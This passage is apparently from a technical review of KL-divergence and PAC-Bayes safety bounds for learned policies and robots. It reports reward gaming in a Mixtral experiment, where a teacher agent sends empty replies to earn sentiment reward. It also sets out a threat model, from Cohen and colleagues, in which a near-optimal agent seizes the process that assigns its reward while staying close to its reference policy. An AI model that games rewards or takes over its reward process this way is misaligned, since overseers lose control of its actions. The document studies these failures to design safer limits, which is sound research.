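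Neither method gives any guarantee for states that the reference policy never visits. The correlation does not constrain rewards there, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad, and both theorems exclude policies that visit those states.

### Rare disasters and rare skills

In principle, a designer could measure the correlation r by having people rate a sample of the reference's behaviour and comparing their ratings with the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward model's mean squared error under the reference is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1−ε. Their argument supports the stronger bound √(1−ε), so an error of 19% of the variance is enough for r to be at least 0.9.

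However, a sample can give a badly wrong value of r if the true reward includes a rare disaster. Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with everything the raters see. In one step in a million, the reference causes a disaster that lowers the true reward by a million times the standard deviation of ordinary rewards, and the proxy does not include it. A sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no disaster. Including the disaster makes the standard deviation of the true reward about 1,000 times as large, which reduces r to 0.0009.

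For the policy with χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.7, the theorem appears to guarantee a gain of 0.29 ordinary standard deviations when r is estimated from the sample. But a policy with that divergence can cause the disaster in 0.1% of its steps and lose about 1,000. The theorem still holds, because with the correct r it guarantees nothing useful. The estimate of r is wrong, and nobody can tell from the sample by how much, because the variance of the true reward is unknown.

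If we only need to limit the probability of disaster, a bound on χ² does so without r or any reward. An event with probability q under the reference has probability at most q + √(χ² · q(1−q)) under the learned policy. For q of one in a million and χ² = 1, this limit is 0.1%, whereas a KL of 1 nat allows 9.5%. Capping the likelihood ratio at t is stricter still and keeps χ² at or below t − 1.

The same inequality prevents the learned policy from often doing what the reference almost never does. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy needs a χ² of about 250,000 to solve it half the time. At r = 0.9, the theorem would then guarantee an improvement only if the proxy reward rose by more than 218 standard deviations, which is possible only if the proxy rewards little besides solving that problem. Chi-squared limits are therefore most useful when the reference is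 already capable and training only has to make its better behaviour more frequent.

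## Reference policies that are themselves learned by imitation

Developers usually can't run the policy they trust, so they train a model to predict the recorded behavior of trusted people and use that model as the reference policy. A KL limit then keeps the learned policy close to the model, although the developers want it to be close to how the people themselves would behave.

### What imitation training secures

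Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, treats demonstrations as a prediction problem. For every recorded action, the imitator pays a loss of ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave that action. On fresh demonstrations,

average loss per episode = entropy of the trusted policy + KL(trusted‖reference).

The entropy does not depend on the imitator, so reducing the loss reduces KL(trusted‖reference). Language models learn to predict text with the same loss.

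With limited data, a bound on this KL is hard to prove, because the KL can be very large if the demonstrators occasionally take an action that the imitator almost never takes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) therefore uses the squared Hellinger distance, Σ(√P − √Q)², which never exceeds 2. Suppose training uses n recorded episodes to select the imitator from N candidate policies, one of which is the trusted policy. With probability at least 1−δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the two policies' trajectory distributions is at most 2 ln(N/δ)/n.

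This guarantee is strong for an imitator that acts alone. If the trusted policy never randomises and total reward lies between 0 and R, the imitator's average reward falls short by at most 8R ln(2N/δ)/n. With a million candidates (N), 10,000 episodes (n) and δ = 1%, the bound is 1.5% of R, however long the episodes are. Older bounds also multiply by the number of steps, because one early mistake can lead the imitator into situations that no demonstration covers. Foster and colleagues avoid this factor by considering only whether the two policies disagree anywhere in an episode, which is equally likely whichever policy is in control. If the trusted policy does randomise, the shortfall may shrink only as 1/√n. In Foster and colleagues' tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with episode length.

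A mistake does little harm if the imitator makes it in only 0.37% of episodes, but an optimised policy can make it in every episode. In the example above, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0037, so in up to 0.37% of episodes the imitator may do something the trusted people never do. If the proxy reward favours that mistake, a learned policy can make it every time with a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln(1/0.0037) ≈ 5.6 nats. Ten times as many demonstrations would raise the required divergence by 2.3 nats.

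### No triangle inequality

Cohen and colleagues show with a two-action example (their Proposition 1) that closeness to an imitator implies no closeness to the person imitated. Suppose the trusted policy never takes some action, while the reference and the learned policy both take it 0.5% of the time. Then

KL(trusted‖reference) ≈ 0.005 nats,
KL(learned‖reference) = 0,
KL(learned‖trusted) = infinite.

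The infinite value shows that the divergence from the learned policy to the trusted policy can be infinite even when both policies have arbitrarily small divergences to the reference. It does not by itself mean frequent harm, since the action still occurs only once in 200 decisions.

Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, but Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting it works less well than limiting KL divergence. They prove that a policy which maximises reward within a total variation limit raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. Those are the actions to avoid if near-maximal reward is dangerous. A limit of 0.01 lets the policy pursue maximal reward in 1% of episodes, including by actions the trusted policy never takes. A finite KL divergence from the trusted policy would rule those actions out. However,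 a total variation limit of 0.01 keeps the probability of any disaster within one percentage point of its probability under the reference policy, which a KL limit of 10 nats does not guarantee.

### Predicting with every program at once

An imitator with more data or a better learning method might seem to solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues therefore study an idealised one, a Bayesian mixture of many competing predictors. Each predictor ν gives a probability for the next action, and the mixture averages them:

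mixture(action) = Σ weight(ν) · ν(action).

After each demonstrated action, every weight is multiplied by the probability its predictor gave that action, and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. This shifts weight toward the predictors that fit the demonstrations better.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, applies this to every predictor that a computer program can express, though no computer can carry it out exactly. A program of L bits starts with weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. This formalizes Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

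The mixture gives any sequence of actions at least the probability that ν gives it, multiplied by ν's starting weight. If a program of L bits describes the trusted policy, KL(trusted‖mixture) is therefore at most L ln 2 nats over the whole record, however long it is. This makes the mixture a nearly ideal imitator, but the same inequality applies to every other program, including those that agree with all the demonstrations so far and would behave quite differently later.

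### The cost of a near-optimal policy

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues concerns what happens after an unprecedented event, meaning one that has not occurred in the agent's history or the demonstrations. An event can be any condition on the history, such as that the next action is likely to send an email to the White House.

The proof takes each program in the mixture and adds an instruction to it. The modified program behaves like the original until the event E occurs, then searches for a policy with near-maximal reward and follows it. The instruction adds at most

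Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits,

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward function, and d is a constant for the search code. The number u is the reward to aim for, multiplied by the mixture's probability for the history so far.

Each modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of its original. Until E occurs, the two make identical predictions, so no demonstration can change the ratio of their weights. When E occurs, the modified programs together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the near-optimal policy. For every sequence of actions, whatever the agent observes,

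mixture(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · near-optimal policy(actions).

Taking logarithms gives KL(near-optimal‖mixture) ≤ Δ ln 2 nats. The printed theorem divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a bound that is valid but about twice as large. If Δ is 50 bits, the total KL divergence is at most 35 nats, even if the agent acts for a million steps.

A learned policy can copy the reference with zero KL divergence until such an event occurs, and then use all the divergence the bound allows. The bound does not depend on how the trusted people actually behave. Even if they would never act like this, the mixture has no data on their behaviour after E, so it still gives such actions some probability.

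The problem comes from the probabilities the reference policy assigns, so capping the likelihood ratio would not remove it. The inequality above holds for every sequence of actions, so a cap of 2^Δ allows the same near-optimal policy as a KL budget of Δ ln 2 nats.

The theorem measures reward by the mixture's predictions of the environment, which may be wrong in a new situation. It also does not prove that a near-optimal policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume this, arguing that an agent could secure maximal reward permanently by taking control of the process that assigns it. Such a policy can have a short description, such as "maximise the sum of rewards", even if carrying it out is complicated.

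### Why more demonstrations barely help

More demonstrations make the mixture a better imitator, but they affect the near-optimal policy's KL divergence from it mainly through K(E), the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. A long record usually already contains the simple events, so the simplest one still missing takes longer to describe. By Proposition 2, this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

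The proof uses the event that exactly T steps have passed, which is new whenever it happens. Some large numbers have very short descriptions. For example, "step one billion" takes only a bit or two more to describe than "step one thousand", since only the exponent changes. A million times as much experience therefore adds about one nat to the KL divergence needed to use such an event.

The proposition does not limit how long the agent must wait for its simple event. If that event is reaching a timestep that is a power of ten, the wait can be up to nine times the agent's experience so far, which may exceed the length of its episode. But real environments contain many other new events. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

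The term K(u) may also grow slightly with the history's length. To aim within about 1% of the maximum reward, one can round u to seven binary digits and an exponent. Specifying this rounded value takes roughly 30 to 40 bits if the history has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000) under the mixture.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained to predict text. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. The reference policy was Mixtral writing the teacher's lines. A separate model, DistilBERT, rated how positive each student reply sounded, and this rating, between 0 and 1, was the agent's reward. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

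The experiments first used a constant KL penalty per token, the usual method in RLHF. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The next version built the limit into the network. One output set the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, and the code mixed the agent's probabilities with the reference's to use that amount. The budget rose from zero to its final value during the first half of training.

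With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then also replied with nothing, which DistilBERT rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish this pattern. After that, empty lines added little KL divergence, because Mixtral assigned high probability to the pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which used a few more nats once and fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With 10 nats, the teacher did not have enough budget to change the spacing, and it established the pattern of empty replies only some of the time, though it used almost its whole budget.

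GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each side won, with 95% margins of 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against reference | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against reference | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

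The researchers also doubled the episodes to 512 tokens and trained the agents further with the same total budgets. This halved the average KL per token, from 0.08 to 0.04 nats for the larger budget. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the episode came after the switch. If KL per token measured how different the behaviour looks, the teacher should have become more normal. This supports limiting the total KL rather than the KL per token.

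### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment shows that a language model can give a simple, unhelpful pattern enough probability for an optimiser to exploit it with little KL divergence from the model. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal, since silence happens to be both simple and well rewarded. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event, and the researchers did not compare reference models trained on different amounts of data.

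Nobody measured the divergence from a trusted policy either. Cohen and colleagues argue that it probably exceeds 10 nats, because they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. That inference works for a policy that is silent in every episode. But the 10-nat agent had only moderate success, and a policy that is silent in half of its episodes could be as little as 4.3 nats from human teachers who are silent in one in 22,000 conversations. The 20-nat agent was more consistent, but showing in the same way that it is more than 20 nats from human teachers would require them to be silent in fewer than one in 485 million conversations.

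The KL divergence may also be low partly because the reference policy's predictions are correct. After several empty turns, a perfect model of human transcripts might also predict more of them. In that case, the sentiment reward and the size of the KL budget are at fault, and even a perfect imitator would have allowed the same behaviour. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a task where they know the trusted policy's exact probabilities, so that they could compare KL(learned‖reference) with KL(learned‖trusted) directly.

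The agents came from only seven training runs, three with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore describe what successful optimisation does within a KL budget, which is the relevant case for safety, rather than what training usually produces.

### Solomonoff induction and real networks

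The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which nobody uses. A trained network does not contain every program, and it need not reserve any probability for a sudden change of behaviour after a new event. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there is a reason to worry about systems that reason more and more carefully. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

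The reply argues persuasively that better prediction alone will not fix the reference policy. An imitator that has never seen people in some situation should be uncertain about what they would do, and an optimiser can exploit that uncertainty. The reply is less persuasive about the size of the effect. A program that searches for good policies would probably need at least 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of ordinary code. At 1,000 bits, the theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy only for budgets of 693 nats or more, so it does not show that a budget of 20 nats would fail with an ideal imitator. But over a million actions, 693 nats is only 0.0007 nats per action.

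A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier mislabels after changes too small to notice. In both cases, an optimiser exploits a flawed function while staying close to a starting point. The comparison does not depend on program lengths, and it suggests that ordinary errors in a network could allow bad behaviour at a small KL divergence from the reference policy, even in familiar situations.

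### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), is a reference that underestimates probabilities wherever it is uncertain. The paper's imitator ranks the predictors by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that predictor and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept predictors assigns. If one predictor gives two actions 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator takes the first with probability 60% and the second with probability 10%. In the remaining 30% of cases, it queries the demonstrator for an action.

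If the trusted policy is among the predictors kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. The divergence can then only be overestimated:

KL(learned‖pessimistic reference) ≥ KL(learned‖trusted).

If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the trusted people's policy, then with probability at least 1−δ that policy always stays among the predictors kept. As long as it does, any budget towards the pessimistic reference is at least as strict as the same budget towards the trusted people, and no policy within a finite budget takes an action they would never take. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

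The remedy fixes the reference policy, but it doesn't fix the limits of the KL budget. The event bound in the first section still allows a policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the trusted people's behavior to frequently cause an accident that they would cause one time in a million.

A cautious reference policy also uses up the KL budget. When its action probabilities add up to only 70%, a learned policy that always acts must diverge from it by at least ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36 nats at that step, so a budget of 10 nats covers at most 28 such steps. The learned policy must therefore be allowed to decline to act, ideally with a person taking over when it does.

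It is unclear how often the imitator would ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum, so the probability tends to zero. They illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator starts with about half a million possible models of her choices. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes here is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to explain why the imitator asked so rarely.

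Their guarantee for the imitator acting alone has the same weakness. Under this guarantee, an event remains unlikely if it would have been sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator. In the restaurant example, the bound can exclude only events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about exp(−10¹⁶).

Both guarantees also assume that the trusted policy is exactly one of the predictors, which is often unrealistic for a human, according to the 2021 paper itself. α also depends on the starting weight of a policy that nobody knows. The most serious problem is that when Cohen and colleagues proposed the method as a reference, nobody knew how to approximate it for a large model, so they could not test it. Training several networks and using the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start. They hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because all the networks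 could miss the same plausible behaviour.

Commenters on LessWrong also disagreed about how much such an agent could achieve. One objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that extrapolating normal behaviour to a new situation need not be harder than extrapolating reward. The first answered that reward can be extrapolated further, because people can recognise a cure for malaria even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues expect performance that is "decently-superhuman" rather than the best possible.

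### Pessimism in the reward instead of the reference

An agent can also be pessimistic about the consequences of its actions, rather than about what people would do. Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already described such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. It defers to a human mentor when uncertain. They prove that it eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and argue informally that it should do better than an imitator because it can exploit patterns it is confident enough about.

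*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies this idea. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is very large. Once the agent has received good rewards for a long time, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected future reward falls to −1 or below.

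The safety proof uses nearly the same construction as Theorem 1. For any simple event E, the prior contains programs that fit all past experience and then give a reward of −L forever once E occurs. Past data cannot rule these programs out, so they keep a weight of at least about 2^(−K(E)). In Theorem 1, similar programs allow a dangerous policy to have a small KL divergence from the reference policy, but here they make the agent overestimate the risk of the new event. If L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where C is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor has done so.

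This guarantee needs no KL limit, but L must double with each extra bit needed to describe the event. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, L must be about a billion. The proof bounds the number of steps on which the agent hands over control for safety, but this bound grows in proportion to L. With that L, γ = 0.99 and an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 7 × 10¹³ steps. The agent is proven to match its best mentor eventually, but this could take longer than any real deployment.

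Ebtekar and Cohen extend the result to all actions that no mentor would ever take, provided short programs describe the mentors. Human mentors probably need very long descriptions, which would make the required L astronomically large. The agent also avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint. The agent is not computable, and the paper contains no experiments.

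*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) tests a different kind of pessimism in actual language-model training. It fine-tunes the reward model to avoid overrating answers, then trains policies with PPO. With the ordinary reward model, policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic reward model, they did better without the penalty, and the best policy was far from the reference in KL. This suggests that a policy can move far from an imperfect reference without exploiting the reward, if the reward is cautious enough where data are lacking. The paper does not test a pessimistic reference, and good average performance is weak evidence that rare disasters won't occur.

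## Robots in unseen environments: PAC-Bayes bounds

In the cases so far, KL divergence measures how differently two policies behave. PAC-Bayes theory instead uses it to measure how much training has narrowed the choice of policy. The designer fixes a probability distribution over policies, the prior, before training, and afterwards chooses a second distribution, the posterior, which favours policies that did well. The KL divergence from posterior to prior then limits how much worse the robot can do in new environments than in the training environments.

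PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the theory was first used to study classifiers. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied it to robots that steer by sensors. The paper uses "environment" to mean anything outside the robot that affects an episode, such as an arrangement of obstacles or an object to grasp.

### From training cost to expected cost

Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The designer draws N training environments at random. With probability at least 1−δ over that draw,

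expected cost in new environments ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(posterior‖prior) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ).

With a KL of 10 nats, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.097. A robot that collides in 5% of its training environments will therefore collide in at most 14.7% of new ones, unless the training environments were an unusually misleading sample, which has at most a 1% chance of happening.

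The proof combines three tools from the first section. Take one policy with average training cost c and true expected cost C, and let

d = c ln(c/C) + (1−c) ln((1−c)/(1−C)).

Averaged over all possible training sets, exp(N·d) is at most 2√N. The same holds after averaging over policies drawn from the prior, because the prior does not depend on the training set. The prior's average of exp(N·d) can therefore exceed 2√N/δ for at most a fraction δ of training sets. For all other training sets, the Donsker–Varadhan formula with f = N·d gives

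average of N·d under the posterior ≤ KL(posterior‖prior) + ln(2√N/δ).

Dividing by N and applying Pinsker's inequality gives the theorem. It holds for all posteriors at once, so the designer may choose the posterior after seeing the results.

If the training cost in the example is zero, the bound without Pinsker's inequality limits the expected cost to 1.9%, compared with 9.7% for the square-root form, which uses Pinsker. Majumdar and colleagues train the robot by minimising the square-root form, then report the tighter bound.

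### Ten nats with a sample behind them

In the first section, a divergence of 10 nats over an episode could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million accident to 76%. In the PAC-Bayes bound, a divergence of 10 nats and the logarithmic term together add 9.7 percentage points to the bound with 1,000 environments and 1.0 with 100,000.

The earlier bounds infer a policy's behaviour from its reference, without observing the policy itself. PAC-Bayes bounds instead use the learned policies' measured costs in N environments. The remaining risk is that training selected policies that happen to suit those environments. The KL divergence measures the amount of this selection, and the same amount distorts the average cost less when N is larger.

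For the same reason, the prior need not be safe. If all the policies that are likely under the prior crash, the posterior has to move far from it, and the bound becomes loose but still holds. In the earlier cases, an unsafe reference policy removed the protection altogether.

The KL can still be too large for the bound to be useful. With a normal distribution over a network's weights, moving one weight's mean by one standard deviation of the prior adds half a nat to the KL. Doing this for a million weights adds 500,000 nats, and bringing the square root down to 0.1 would then take 25 million environments. Small sets of policies avoid this problem. With a uniform prior over 50 policies, the KL is at most ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

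### Guarantees and measured success

Majumdar and colleagues used 50 such policies for a simulated ground vehicle. The policies differed in how sharply they turned the vehicle away from nearby obstacles. They also trained a neural network to grasp objects with a simulated arm, and flew a small drone around real obstacles.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, obtained the prior from human demonstrations. Their network takes five or ten extra numbers as input, and different values produce different ways of doing the task. Training adjusts only the distribution of those numbers, which keeps the KL divergence small. They tested the method on grasping mugs, pushing boxes to a target and driving around furniture.

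The table gives the results with δ = 0.01. Success means 1 minus the average cost.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle among obstacles | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% | – |
| Ground vehicle among obstacles | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% | – |
| Ground vehicle among obstacles | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% | – |
| Grasping varied objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% | – |
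| Drone among obstacles | 1,000 | 88.6% | – | 18 of 20 flights |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 80%, 87%, 93% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Driving around furniture | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | – |

All the guarantees held in simulation and were close enough to the measured rates to be informative. Such bounds are rare in the earlier sections, where many were vacuous at the settings researchers used. Minimising the bound also improved performance. A grasping network trained on the bound succeeded with 82% of new objects, compared with 78% for one trained on the cost alone.

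The hardware trials are too small to test the guarantees. A drone with a true success rate of 80% has about a one-in-five chance of completing at least 18 of 20 flights. The flights also did not test the policy on real sensor readings, because the drone had no obstacle sensor. A motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer calculated the readings a depth sensor would have given.

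Two of the three runs of the easy pushing task fell below the guarantee. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arm, but chance could also explain the shortfall. Across the three runs, the robot succeeded in 39 of 45 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a robot that exactly met the guarantee would do that badly or worse 39% of the time. A robot as good as the simulated one would do so only about 6% of the time, so performance probably dropped somewhat between simulation and reality. The comparison is also imprecise because the guarantee applies to a continuous cost based on the box's final distance from the target, while the hardware figures appear to be counts of successes.

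### Independent environments and an honest prior

The theorem requires that the training environments be drawn independently from one distribution and that new environments come from the same distribution. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, a 2026 review, also treats how the data are generated as central to any such guarantee.

The distribution a bound covers can be narrower than the task's name suggests. In the mug experiment, Ren and colleagues divided 50 mug shapes among demonstrations, training and testing, and rescaled each shape many times. The 500 training environments therefore contain fewer than 50 different shapes. Strictly, the 93.0% applies to new sizes and positions of the training shapes, not to mugs in general. The high success rates with other mugs, including 25 real ones, are separate evidence that the skill carries over. In the furniture task,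 every environment was the same simulated home, with one table and one chair in different places.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that typical reinforcement learning violates the assumptions of independent data and bounded cost. Successive steps of an episode depend on each other, and the policy influences which states enter the data. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating a whole environment as one data point. They can also handle random disturbances within an environment, and these add nothing to the KL if they have the same distribution under the prior and posterior.

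Bounded cost matters because the margin grows with the range of costs. If costs run from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the 0.097 in the example becomes 9.7. Capping large costs keeps the range small but, like clipping a reward, weakens the incentive to avoid the worst outcomes.

The designer must also choose the prior without looking at the N environments that enter the bound. Suppose a policy has memorised 1,000 training environments and fails everywhere else. If the designer uses that policy as the prior, the KL is zero, the training cost is zero, and the formula wrongly limits the expected cost to 6.6%.

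Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, avoid this by training the prior on one set of environments and computing the bound on another. Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, use artificial environments for the prior, such as hollow cylinders in place of mugs. They generate many artificial datasets, train one policy on each and set a uniform prior over these policies. They then use a dataset of real-world objects or scenes to determine the posterior. The bound still holds if the cylinders are unrealistic, though it may be looser. For drone navigation and mug grasping, the guaranteed success rates were between 80% and 95%.

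The guarantee bounds the average cost of policies drawn at random from the posterior. If that average is at most 10%, there could still be a one-in-five chance of drawing a policy with a cost of 50%. A manufacturer who draws one policy and installs it on 10,000 robots might therefore install a bad one on all of them. Drawing a new policy for each environment would keep the average within the bound.

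With a finite set of policies, the designer can instead put all the probability on one policy. For 50 policies and 1,000 environments, the margin is then 8.0 percentage points. This does not work with a normal distribution over network weights, because a single network has probability zero under the prior, so the KL is infinite. Majumdar and colleagues list guarantees for fixed policies as future work, since safety-critical uses may require them.

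### A KL ball around the simulator

When the training environments come from a simulator, the bound covers only new environments from that simulator. Majumdar and colleagues note that one could run the training episodes on the real robot instead, which may be practical for grasping but not for tasks where failures are dangerous.

The theorem also extends to a set of possible real worlds, the KL ball of all environment distributions whose KL divergence from the simulator's is at most B. The first section's inequality for single events converts the bound on the cost in simulation into a bound on the cost in all of these worlds. In that inequality, the costs in simulation and in the real world replace the event's two probabilities, and B replaces the KL divergence between policies.

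In the paper's experiment, the training obstacles were mostly small, while all sizes were equally likely in the test environments. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.082 nats. With 10,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate was 93.4% for the training distribution alone and 81.5% for every distribution in the KL ball around it. The robot trained with the second bound succeeded in 92.0% of the test environments.

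The ordinary guarantee of 93.4% would therefore have been false for this robot after the shift, although the 91.1% guarantee from only 1,000 training environments would still have held. More simulated data tightened the bound until its slack no longer covered the difference between training and test.

The learned policies failed in about 5.6% of training environments. Even if their failure rate across the training distribution were known to be exactly 5.6%, the KL ball would still allow a rate of about 17%, and more simulated data cannot close that gap. The size of B is also hard to determine for real environments, because their distribution is unknown. Majumdar and colleagues could calculate it because they had written both distributions themselves.

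A KL ball of any radius excludes every real world that contains something the simulator never produces, however minor. If real buildings have glass doors and the simulator has none, KL(real‖simulated) is infinite. It is also infinite if every simulated floor has a friction of exactly 0.5 and the real floor has 0.51. But even a small ball allows large changes in how often simulated events happen. A ball of 0.082 nats includes worlds in which an event with a simulated probability of one in a million occurs in 1% of environments.

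*Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025) estimates the worst performance a walking humanoid robot might have outside the simulator by applying a KL limit to the distribution of states the robot visits. To make the calculation tractable, the method limits the chi-squared divergence instead, which is never smaller than KL. This can exclude distributions that the KL limit would allow, so the worst case it finds may be too mild, particularly for rare states.

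### Moving the environment instead of reweighting it

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) replaces the KL ball with a Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Changing a fixed friction coefficient from 0.5 to 0.51 gives a Wasserstein distance of 0.01 but an infinite KL divergence. A Wasserstein ball can therefore include distributions with events that the simulator never produces.

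Their theorem needs a limit on the cost's sensitivity. If changing the environment by a distance x changes the controller's cost by at most Lx, then moving to any distribution in a ball of radius ρ raises the expected cost by at most Lρ. Adding this to a PAC-Bayes bound gives

worst expected cost ≤ average of (training cost + Lρ) + √( 2 · average σ² · (KL + ln(N/δ)) / (N−1) ),

with both averages over the posterior. The cost need not be bounded, but under the training distribution its tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Both L and σ depend on the controller, so training on this bound favours controllers that react little to disturbances.

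Herceg and Antunes criticise the KL version because it adds a constant that is the same for every controller. This is true of the term B in the formula that Majumdar and colleagues minimise. In their final bound, the increase depends on the controller's cost in simulation, but two controllers with the same cost get the same increase, even if one is far more sensitive to changes in the environment.

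The experiment simulated a simple linear system with two state variables over ten steps. Random disturbances had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 22 coordinates, so a typical disturbance was about 0.09 long. The ball's radius of 0.08 allowed the average disturbance to shift by almost the length of a typical one. Under a shift inside the ball, the measured cost exceeded the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound at every sample size, while the new bound held. The controller trained on the new bound also had a lower cost after the shift.

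For linear systems, L follows from a matrix calculation. For a robot that learns from camera images and touches objects, a useful value may be impossible to find. The theorem also doesn't cover the simplest safety cost, 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, because moving an obstacle by a millimetre can change that cost from 0 to 1. The KL version has no such restriction. The designer still has to choose ρ without knowing the real distribution.

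*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) addresses a different weakness, which is that an average does not show whether the system is stable. According to Herceg and Antunes, this line of work considers only controllers that keep the system stable by construction, and uses PAC-Bayes to bound their cost. It still assumes that the cost is bounded and that the distribution is the same in training and use.

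### What a low average cost leaves open

A guarantee on average performance across environments allows a robot to fail every time in some of them. If 5% of homes have a glass door and the robot crashes into every one, its average collision rate can still be 5%. It would then meet a guaranteed success rate of 90% while failing every customer who has a glass door.

The guarantee also doesn't cover harms that the cost in the formula omits. Veer and Majumdar trained a simulated drone and a simulated four-legged robot, using 4,000 environments for each. The guaranteed costs were 21.6% and 20.7%, and the measured costs were 18.4% and 17.8%. They describe the drone's result as getting through 78% of unseen obstacle courses. However, the drone's cost was the share of the flight time remaining when it crashed, so the result ensures only that the drone flies for at least 78% of the available time on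 average. A drone that crashed in every course after 79% of the time would have a cost of 21% and meet the guarantee.

*PAC-DP* (2026) bounds a quantity further removed from the task. It trains diffusion policies, which produce a robot's movements by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The bound applies to the training loss, which measures how well the network removes noise from demonstrated movements, and not to the rate of failed grasps or collisions. Policies trained on this bound succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies in manipulation tasks, particularly with few demonstrations. The tests included a real robot arm.

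Guaranteeing that disasters are rare takes a very large sample. With a KL of 10 nats and δ = 0.01, guaranteeing a disaster rate below one in a million takes about 24 million training environments without a single disaster. The obstacle simulations of Majumdar and colleagues took about 0.01 seconds each, so one computer could run that many in three days. The guarantee would hold for the simulator's distribution of environments. Extending it to all distributions within a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the simulator's would raise the bound on the disaster rate from one in a million to 0.16%.

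## Language models after further training: how KL is computed and which prompts it covers

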